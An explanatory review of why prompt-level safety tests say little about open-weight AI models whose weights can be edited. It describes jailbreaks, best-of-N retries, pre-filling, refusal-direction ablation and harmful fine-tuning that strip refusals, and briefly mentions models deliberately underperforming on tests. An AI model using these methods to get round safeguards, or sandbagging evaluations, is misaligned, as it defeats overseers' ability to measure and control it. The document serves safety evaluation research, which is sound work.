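# What prompt-level safety tests show about AI models whose weights can be edited

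## Open weights, refusal training and the two kinds of safety test

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface. Releasing the weights does not make a model fully open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires an account of the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one.

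Developers often test open-weight and closed models for safety in the same way, by sending hostile requests and counting how often the model complies. This is a prompt-level test, which varies only the text and leaves the weights as released. In a tampering test, the tester changes the weights, or the signals inside the running model, and then measures how the model behaves. A prompt-level test covers most of what an ordinary outsider could try on a closed model. But it leaves out a large part of what anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can do, so it is unclear how much a good score shows about that model's safety.

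### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a chain of layers that each take in a list of numbers and compute a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the layers as interconnected nodes and the weights as the strengths of the connections between them. In its simplest form, a layer computes h = f(Wx), where x is the input list, W is a table of weights, f is a fixed, simple function, and h is the output list, whose numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same between conversations, but the model computes new activations for each piece of text. Someone who has a copy of the model can tamper with it by changing W or by adjusting h while the model runs.

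Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and is good at continuing text. Post-training then turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained weights without paying for the training.

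Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank fine-tuning uses less memory because it freezes the original table W and trains only a small add-on, BA. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 8,000, less than 1% as many. The owner can merge the add-on into the weights or share it as a small separate file.

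Cheap methods matter because hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best AI within a year.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A base model does not reliably decline harmful requests. Developers teach it to do so in the part of post-training called refusal training. Typically they collect harmful requests, write or generate suitable refusals, and fine-tune the model to imitate those refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer.

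Refusal training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so further training or suppressing an internal signal can undo it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights. A model that refuses a question, such as one about a pathogen, may well still contain the answer.

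A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. For example, people have written the request in a cipher or a language rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they build such attacks themselves and train the model to handle them. This helps, and many current models resist most of the older tricks. But developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

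### Who can reach the inside of a model

Security researchers classify access by how much of a system's inner workings a person can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to AI. With black-box access, a person can write inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it. Gradients measure how the output would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. Training relies on them, as do many automated searches for jailbreaks. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

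| Who | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted service | Send text and read replies | Filter, monitor, suspend the account, replace the model |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The same, and submit training examples that alter a copy on the provider's servers | All of the above, and inspect the training examples |
| Someone who downloads the weights | Read, run, change and share everything | Publish a better model and hope people switch |
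| Thief of closed weights | The same as a downloader | Pursue the thief, if the developer notices the theft |

Closed models are also exposed to some tampering, because commercial fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights without seeing them. This is a limited form of what Casper, Kolt and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which people can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the studies showing models' vulnerability to tampering used such services. The provider can, however, refuse a suspicious job.

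Someone who steals a closed model's weights can edit them and run the model without its filters, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Any assurance that rests on those filters, or on outsiders being unable to edit the model, lasts only as long as the weights stay secret.

Limited access restricts honest testers in the same way as attackers. An auditor with black-box access can run a fixed set of questions, try jailbreaks by hand and use some automated attacks. The auditor needs more access to fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, or to search its activations for weak points. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that input-output testing of released models is useful but does not let an auditor assess what happens after someone modifies the model.

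### What the developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI product on a website is rarely just a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models with an interface and other components. One common component is a filter, a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. The provider may also monitor for patterns of misuse, ask customers to identify themselves, and ban some of them.

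Almost none of these safeguards work once the weights are published. People who download the model may also receive a filter, but they can choose not to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The developer can't monitor the text, because it never passes through the developer's computers, and there is no account to ban. AISI still sees value in releasing a filter with the weights, because it guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives companies that build products on the model a safeguard to include.

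A developer also cannot recall a model once it has released the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Had the same fault turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a repaired one, but it could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines. Halting downloads still slows the spread of a faulty model, and a safer replacement may make it obsolete sooner.

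Some people want open weights because of this permanence. A hospital or laboratory can run the model without sending data to the provider, and know that nobody will alter or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights, including part of AISI's. But the developer has to judge the risk correctly before release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

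### How far open-weight models lag behind

How much harm a mistaken release could do depends on the model's capabilities, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap using an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is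 wider.

For cybersecurity, the estimated lags are somewhat longer. Writing for Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so it may be a little out of date. AISI tested earlier models in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It thought its tests probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because it had put no special effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

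These numbers come from different tests, so they support only a rough trend, but all of them indicate a lag of less than a year. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that appears this winter in a closed model, behind filters and account checks, will probably be available without those safeguards before next winter.

### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

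An attack success rate means little unless we know which requests the testers chose, how they judged the replies, and how many tries they allowed. Extra tries can raise the rate sharply. If a model refuses a certain request nine times in ten, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but a small number of repeat attempts was enough to get past the refusal.

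A simple success rate also counts all compliant replies equally, even though some jailbreaks produce replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, grades the quality of harmful compliance from 0 to 1. In its original form, a second language model classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and refusals score 0. It rates every other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, and the score is (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8. A vague but plausible reply with ratings of 2 and 4 gets 0.5. The grader doesn't check whether instructions would work in practice, so a detailed and confident reply can still score well when it is wrong.

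Neither measure fully separates what a model will do from what it knows. WMDP-Bio mainly measures knowledge. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024, and it consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. It is a proxy because its makers chose questions close to hazardous knowledge and avoided publishing the most dangerous material. A high score shows that a model has relevant background knowledge, but it is harder to tell whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. A score near 25% suggests that the model lacks that knowledge. However, developers sometimes apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge that a model has acquired. The knowledge may only be suppressed, in which case further training can bring the score back up.

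MMLU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. MMLU-Pro is harder and offers up to ten options, which lowers the score from guessing to roughly 10%. Neither has much to do with safety directly, but testers use them to see how much general ability a model loses when it is changed. If an attacker removes a model's refusals and its MMLU score falls from 80% to 40%, the model is compliant but of little use to the attacker. A developer's safeguard that caused the same drop would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

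## What a passed prompt test does and does not show

Testers learn much more from a prompt-level test when the model complies with a harmful request than when it refuses every request. Compliance reveals a fault that anyone can exploit, including someone who edits the weights. Refusals can't prove that the model has no such fault, and the limited number of prompts in a test makes it harder to rule out rare failures.

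### Three worst cases

Let h(x, w) be the average harmfulness of a model's replies to prompt x when its weights are w, on a scale from 0 to 1 such as StrongREJECT's. Call the released weights w₀. Let T be the prompts that testers tried, X all possible prompts, and D all the changes to the weights that an attacker can make within some budget of computing, data, money and skill. Now compare three worst cases:

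- A is the largest h(x, w₀) for any x in T.
- B is the largest h(x, w₀) for any x in X.
- C is the largest h(x, w₀ + d) for any x in X and any d in D.

Then A ≤ B, because the tested prompts are among all possible prompts, and B ≤ C, because D includes d = 0, since an attacker who can edit the weights can also leave them alone.

If testers find that A is 0.9, an attacker with the weights can do at least 0.9 worth of harm. If A is 0, B and C could still be anything from 0 to 1, because the inequality doesn't limit the gaps between the three values. Researchers have to measure those gaps. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried prompts and weight changes on the same models, and fine-tuning was usually more effective.

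Testers can't close the gap between A and B by trying every prompt. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Testers therefore rely on hunches and search programs to choose prompts, and the worst behavior they find is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do.

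A failure on a prompt test carries over to an attacker who can edit the model's weights only if the failure is real, and crude grading produces false failures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and sent them to three small open-weight models. A grader that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successful attacks, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted four. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English, which were clearly not jailbreaks. They had no human labels for the full set, so they could not calculate either grader's error rate.

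### What 300 refusals show

Suppose testers draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection, send each one once, and get no harmful replies. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials with no harmful replies, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

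This limit applies only to prompts drawn at random from that collection. An attacker instead searches for prompts that work and keeps them. Many benchmarks aren't random samples either, because their makers wrote or picked the requests by hand, so it is often hard to say what population the 1% applies to.

Even a true success rate of 1% can give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each try at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation depends on independence, because an average of 1% could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request makes no difference.

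Real models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and fit a curve to how those chances vary. In their model, the share of requests for which all N tries fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very unlikely to succeed. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries: against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The researchers warn that the fitted curve may change if the set of requests, the attack, the model or the grader changes.

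Nguyen and colleagues show how much a single try can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, without a jailbreak. With one try per request, the StrongREJECT-style grader flagged no replies as harmful. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and the grader flagged at least one harmful reply for 25 of the 50 requests. Both results are possible because a request with only a 0.7% chance of success per try has about even odds of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Some of the 25 may be grading errors, since taking the reply graded most harmful out of 100 also selects for the grader's mistakes, and some of the replies were incoherent.

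Testers can look for this hidden risk without asking the same question hundreds of times. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) builds a limited part of that tree, has a grader label the ends of the branches, and computes the probability of reaching a harmful one. This can distinguish two models that both refused in testing but had very different chances of complying.

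Rare triggers are even harder to detect. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, then 300 random prompts will miss the problem 97% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that neither a fixed list of prompts nor one that adapts to the replies can reliably estimate the risk when m × ε is no more than about 1, where m is the number of tests and ε is the share of test prompts that trigger the behaviour. It also uses standard ideas from cryptography to show that a model can contain a trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find. Someone would have to plant such a trigger, but the sampling problem arises whenever users make requests that testers rarely thought to try.

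All of these figures describe one set of weights. Once someone edits the weights, the 1% figure no longer applies, because nobody has sampled the edited model's responses. Its failure rate might be 0%, 1% or 99%, and we can't work out which from the original 300 refusals.

### What access to the inside adds

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that even a model the public will use only through a website should get a white-box audit. Their central point is that black-box tests can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can rule them out unless the auditor makes assumptions about how the system behaves.

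Two of their other points apply directly to models with open weights. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a hosted service declines a request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped it. The difference hardly matters to the service's users, but a downloaded copy may run without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

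White-box access makes it more efficient to search for prompts that cause unsafe behaviour. A program can use gradients, instead of guessing, to work out which small change to a prompt would push the model towards complying. Such searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Many black-box attacks begin with white-box access to a different model. The attacker finds a string that works on an open-weight model and then tries it on a closed one, a method that succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Altering a model's activations directly sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger with text.

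One objection to giving auditors this much access is that weights or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their tools through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a model whose weights are about to be public. A more serious limitation is that white-box tools are immature. Nobody can yet read a large model's internals well enough to list everything it knows, so a white-box audit that finds nothing is better evidence than a black-box audit that finds nothing, but it still isn't a guarantee.

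### Certified prompt defences

Certifying something means justifying an explicit conclusion about a specified attacker with specified means. A few defences against jailbreaks are certified by a mathematical proof. Such a proof can cover every prompt of a certain kind, including prompts nobody has tried, which ordinary testing can't.

The simplest to follow is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It guards against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request to confuse the model. Suppose the attacker adds five tokens to the end. The procedure removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit of, say, 20, and runs a filter on each shortened version. After five removals, only the original request remains. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt, whatever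 the five tokens were.

Because of the proof, researchers can measure the protection without running any attacks. The procedure catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter catches of plain harmful requests. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the job caught all 120 in its test. With the limit set at 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version also let through 97% of safe prompts.

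The guarantee covers only added text up to the chosen length. If the attacker rewords the request or puts it in a cipher, removing tokens won't recover the original. Stronger guarantees also require more computation. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to check every way of removing them. With a limit of six tokens, this took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier.

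Other certificates rely on randomly changing the prompt. SmoothLLM, by Alexander Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models and found that the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. In one of their fitted curves, attacks still worked about 10% of the time after ten changes, and the curve levelled off at around 4%.

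They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that attacks with at least k changed characters succeed with probability no more than ε. In their worked example for Llama 2, k is 6 and ε is 5%, and ten copies of each prompt are typically enough to reach a 95% chance of stopping the kind of attack they tested. The new guarantee is more believable than the original, but it depends on measurements of a particular model under particular attacks, so someone would have to measure ε again after any fine-tuning.

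In a prompt-level safety test, "white-box" access can mean that the attacker can read the model's weights but not edit them. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. It describes a defense that hides random parts of the user's text from the model, repeats this many times, and takes a vote. The attacker has "full white-box access to the model", but can change only a limited number of tokens in their own message and can't change the template that the application puts around it. Someone running a downloaded copy can rewrite the template, skip the vote, or retrain the model.

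*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proves bounds on the probability that the model itself, rather than a wrapped version of it, produces harmful output. The method explores parts of the tree of possible replies. So far, each bound covers only one prompt. The probabilities in the tree come from the weights, so the bound no longer applies after the weights are edited.

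Each of these proofs assumes that either the weights or the system around them stays fixed. The proofs can set an upper bound on part of B in the inequality, which is a real improvement on testing for anyone who runs a hosted service, but they don't bound C.

### A safe rated for fifteen minutes

A limited guarantee can be useful if its limits are stated. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses burglary ratings for safes as a model. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable, but buyers can use it to judge whether the safe is adequate, given what they have to protect and how soon the police would arrive.

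According to ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), testers attack a TL-15 safe only at the door and front face. A buyer worried about someone cutting through the back needs a TL-15X6, for which testers also attack the body. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a separate scale for gun safes, in which one technician with common hand tools gets five minutes at the lowest level and two technicians with carbide drills get ten minutes at a higher level.

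An honest claim about a language model might read: "We sent 300 requests, drawn at random from this collection, once each to the released weights at this temperature, and this grader found no harmful replies." Readers can then see which attack was tried, how much effort went into it, and that the test did not cover edited weights. Qi and colleagues likewise ask developers who say their safeguards survive editing to either test against the whole range of changes an attacker could make or say exactly which changes they considered.

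The comparison with safes fails on time limits. A fifteen-minute limit is meaningful for a safe because a burglar usually has to open it on the spot. A TL-15 safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, which makes it hard to carry off. Someone who downloads a model is like a burglar who has taken the safe home. He can work without setting off an alarm, and if one attempt ruins the model, he can start again with a fresh copy. He will rarely run out of time, so a budget for such an attacker has to count computing, data, money and skill.

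### Willingness and ability

Most prompt-level safety tests count how often a model refuses to help. They don't measure whether it is able to help, which is usually the more important question for models with open weights.

| | Model has the dangerous ability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Passes the refusal test, but an attacker who removes the refusals gets the ability | Passes, and an attacker must also supply the ability |
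| Model does not refuse | Fails, and anyone can use the ability | Gives useless answers, which a crude grader may count as failures |

A refusal test gives the same result for both cells in the top row. Llama 3 8B Instruct is a small Meta model with ordinary refusal training, but its refusals don't mean it lacks background knowledge. It answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly when Che and colleagues tested it, compared with 25% for guessing.

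A single reply can be hard to classify because a model may say that it won't do something, that it can't, or both. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that can operate software, reports refusals and claims of inability separately. It doesn't count a claim of inability alone as a refusal, but adds that such a reply doesn't show the model was willing.

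A high refusal count may also be partly due to a model's oversensitivity to certain words. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models refuse harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones, and that fine-tuning can reduce these refusals without weakening safety.

Tests of ability, like tests of willingness, give strong evidence in only one direction. A high score shows that the model has the ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks it, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it refused some questions and the grader marked them wrong. The model may even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers have gotten models to do by instructing or fine-tuning them. For a low score to be good evidence that the ability is missing, testers have to eliminate refusals first and then put serious effort into eliciting the ability.

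### Where prompt tests are the right tool

Prompt tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and its results match how that system would behave in practice. That behavior is what matters to people who use the model as released.

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users, from worst-case security, which concerns the most determined attacker. Prompt tests work well for measuring average-case safety. A student who asks a model about medication doses, or a company that uses one to answer angry customers, will not retrain it or send the same request 100 times. If testers draw their prompts from real conversations, the failure rate they measure is a fair estimate of how often the model will fail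 for such users.

The more widely a model is used, the more prompts testers still need. An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 harmful replies in a million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure.

Prompt tests are also informative about hosted copies of open-weight models. Many people use a company that runs the model on its own servers instead of downloading the weights. If the company doesn't edit the weights, its customers can do roughly what a closed model's users can, so B is the worst case that matters for them.

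A passed prompt test applies to a hosted model only if the host serves the same model that the testers examined. A different temperature or system prompt (the standing instructions that a host puts before each conversation) can change the results. Hosts also often store the weights with less precise numbers to save memory. This changes the model, though it isn't an attack, and Che and colleagues point to earlier work in which it weakened the effects of unlearning. A host that compresses a model in this way should repeat the prompt tests on the compressed version.

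## Why refusals disappear when the weights are changed

Compressing a model can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Someone trying to remove a model's refusals can usually weaken them far more, with little effort, because refusal in many chat models depends on a small part of what the network computes. The model mostly keeps the abilities that the refusals blocked users from reaching.

### One direction in the activations

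Researchers treat a layer's activation, often thousands of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. In a two-number example, the activation (3, 4) contains three units of the horizontal direction. Removing that direction leaves (0, 4), with the vertical part unchanged.

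In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction that strongly affected refusals. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but most of these refusals disappeared when the researchers suppressed the direction. When they added the direction while the models handled harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since suppressing the direction reduced refusals and adding it produced them, there is good evidence that it helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

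This kind of suppression is called refusal ablation. Someone who has the weights can make it permanent by editing them, and Arditi and colleagues show that the result is mathematically equivalent to suppressing the direction while the model runs. The edited model is an ordinary file that other people can download and use. The edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and the researchers put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

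They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The figures below are attack success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Original weights | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

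Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and the edited 70B model still looks quite safe with that prompt in place. But whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to include the prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for them.

The edit had little effect on general ability. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Among the largest models in each family, the worst MMLU loss was 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the same models. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a drop is unsurprising.

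Some jailbreak prompts seem to act on the same signal. Arditi and colleagues took a gibberish string that defeats refusals in Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful requests. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level they saw for harmless requests, whereas it stayed high with a random string of the same length. Parts of the network that normally take information from the harmful words in the request took it from the gibberish instead. They tested only one string on one small model, so the result may not explain jailbreaks in general.

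The researchers call their finding an existence proof. They don't know what the direction represents, and it could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also warn that larger and later models might work differently. There is at least some evidence from a much newer model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that when Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

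### Refusals that use several directions

Later work has found that refusal is more complex than the 2024 title suggests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that control refusal rather than compare averages. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

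Two directions can be at right angles and still influence each other, because later layers mix them. So Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that stay equally strong when the others are suppressed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them at once removed more refusals, with diminishing returns after about four. This suggests the model has more than one mechanism for refusing. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have hidden some of the differences.

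Their search also produced a more precise edit, which lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than the original method did, so part of the damage Arditi and colleagues measured came from an imperfect choice of direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) proposes a somewhat different geometry, in which refusal occupies a continuous region and many closely related directions express it.

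Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The style of the refusals varied, with some directions producing replies about law and safety and others producing short expressions of confusion.

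Suppressing the directions revealed more of the differences between them. With the safety direction suppressed, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or otherwise unsuitable. On a common pool of requests that the models had refused, suppressing a single direction usually removed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups removed 87% in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama 3.

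Joad and colleagues conclude that the different refusals share a core, with a long tail of features specific to a subject or style. They also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. Such backups could make refusals harder to remove. But in the models that Joad and colleagues tested, which had ordinary refusal training, one change to the shared core still removed most refusals.

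### What fine-tuning undoes

In 2023, before refusal ablation was introduced, several groups reported that fine-tuning on harmful examples was enough to undo refusal training. Lermen and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning to undo it in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Arditi and colleagues cite two other studies from that year, by Yang and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, in which the models lost very little general ability.

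Those results are three years old and concern models that few people still use, but newer models have the same weakness. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models, including the 405-billion-parameter version, using only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Developers typically use far more examples to train such models to refuse.

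Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and Pelrine and colleagues found the same that year. A company might train a model on customer-service records that contain nothing harmful and end up with a model that refuses less. If the company publishes that model or offers it to customers, people who never edited the weights can exploit the change. The original developer's prompt tests would not detect it, because they were run before the company's training.

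### A thin wrapper, or the first few words

A few dozen examples, or one suppressed direction, can undo a safeguard that took much more work to create. One explanation is that safety training adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that it leaves intact. Arditi and colleagues cite several early studies, including Jain and colleagues (2023), which suggest that fine-tuning does little to alter the relevant circuitry inside a model. In another of these studies, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to be less toxic, then found that they could reverse the change by rescaling a small number of weights.

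If the wrapper explanation is right, a model that loses its refusals should keep its abilities. The MMLU results fit this well. So does a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Minionese* (2026), that models have one direction associated with harmfulness and a separate one associated with refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still contain the information that the request is harmful.

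Safety training seems to strengthen a tendency to refuse that base models already have, whereas the image of a wrapper suggests that it adds something entirely new. Kissane and colleagues (2024), whom Joad and colleagues cite, found that base models already refuse a substantial number of harmful requests, although their refusal mechanism is much weaker. They also found that refusal directions from chat models work in the corresponding base models. An attacker can still suppress this tendency about as easily as if safety training had created it.

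A second explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Each token of a reply depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. If safety training mostly changes the opening, anything that gets the model past its first few words without a refusal will also get the rest of the answer.

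There is good evidence that the opening of a model's reply affects whether it refuses. Dombrowski and colleagues list "pre-filling", in which the user supplies the start of the reply, among the methods that get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, a November 2026 paper, describes a similar effect with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where the model has to answer with a letter. The paper also relates the effect to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described.

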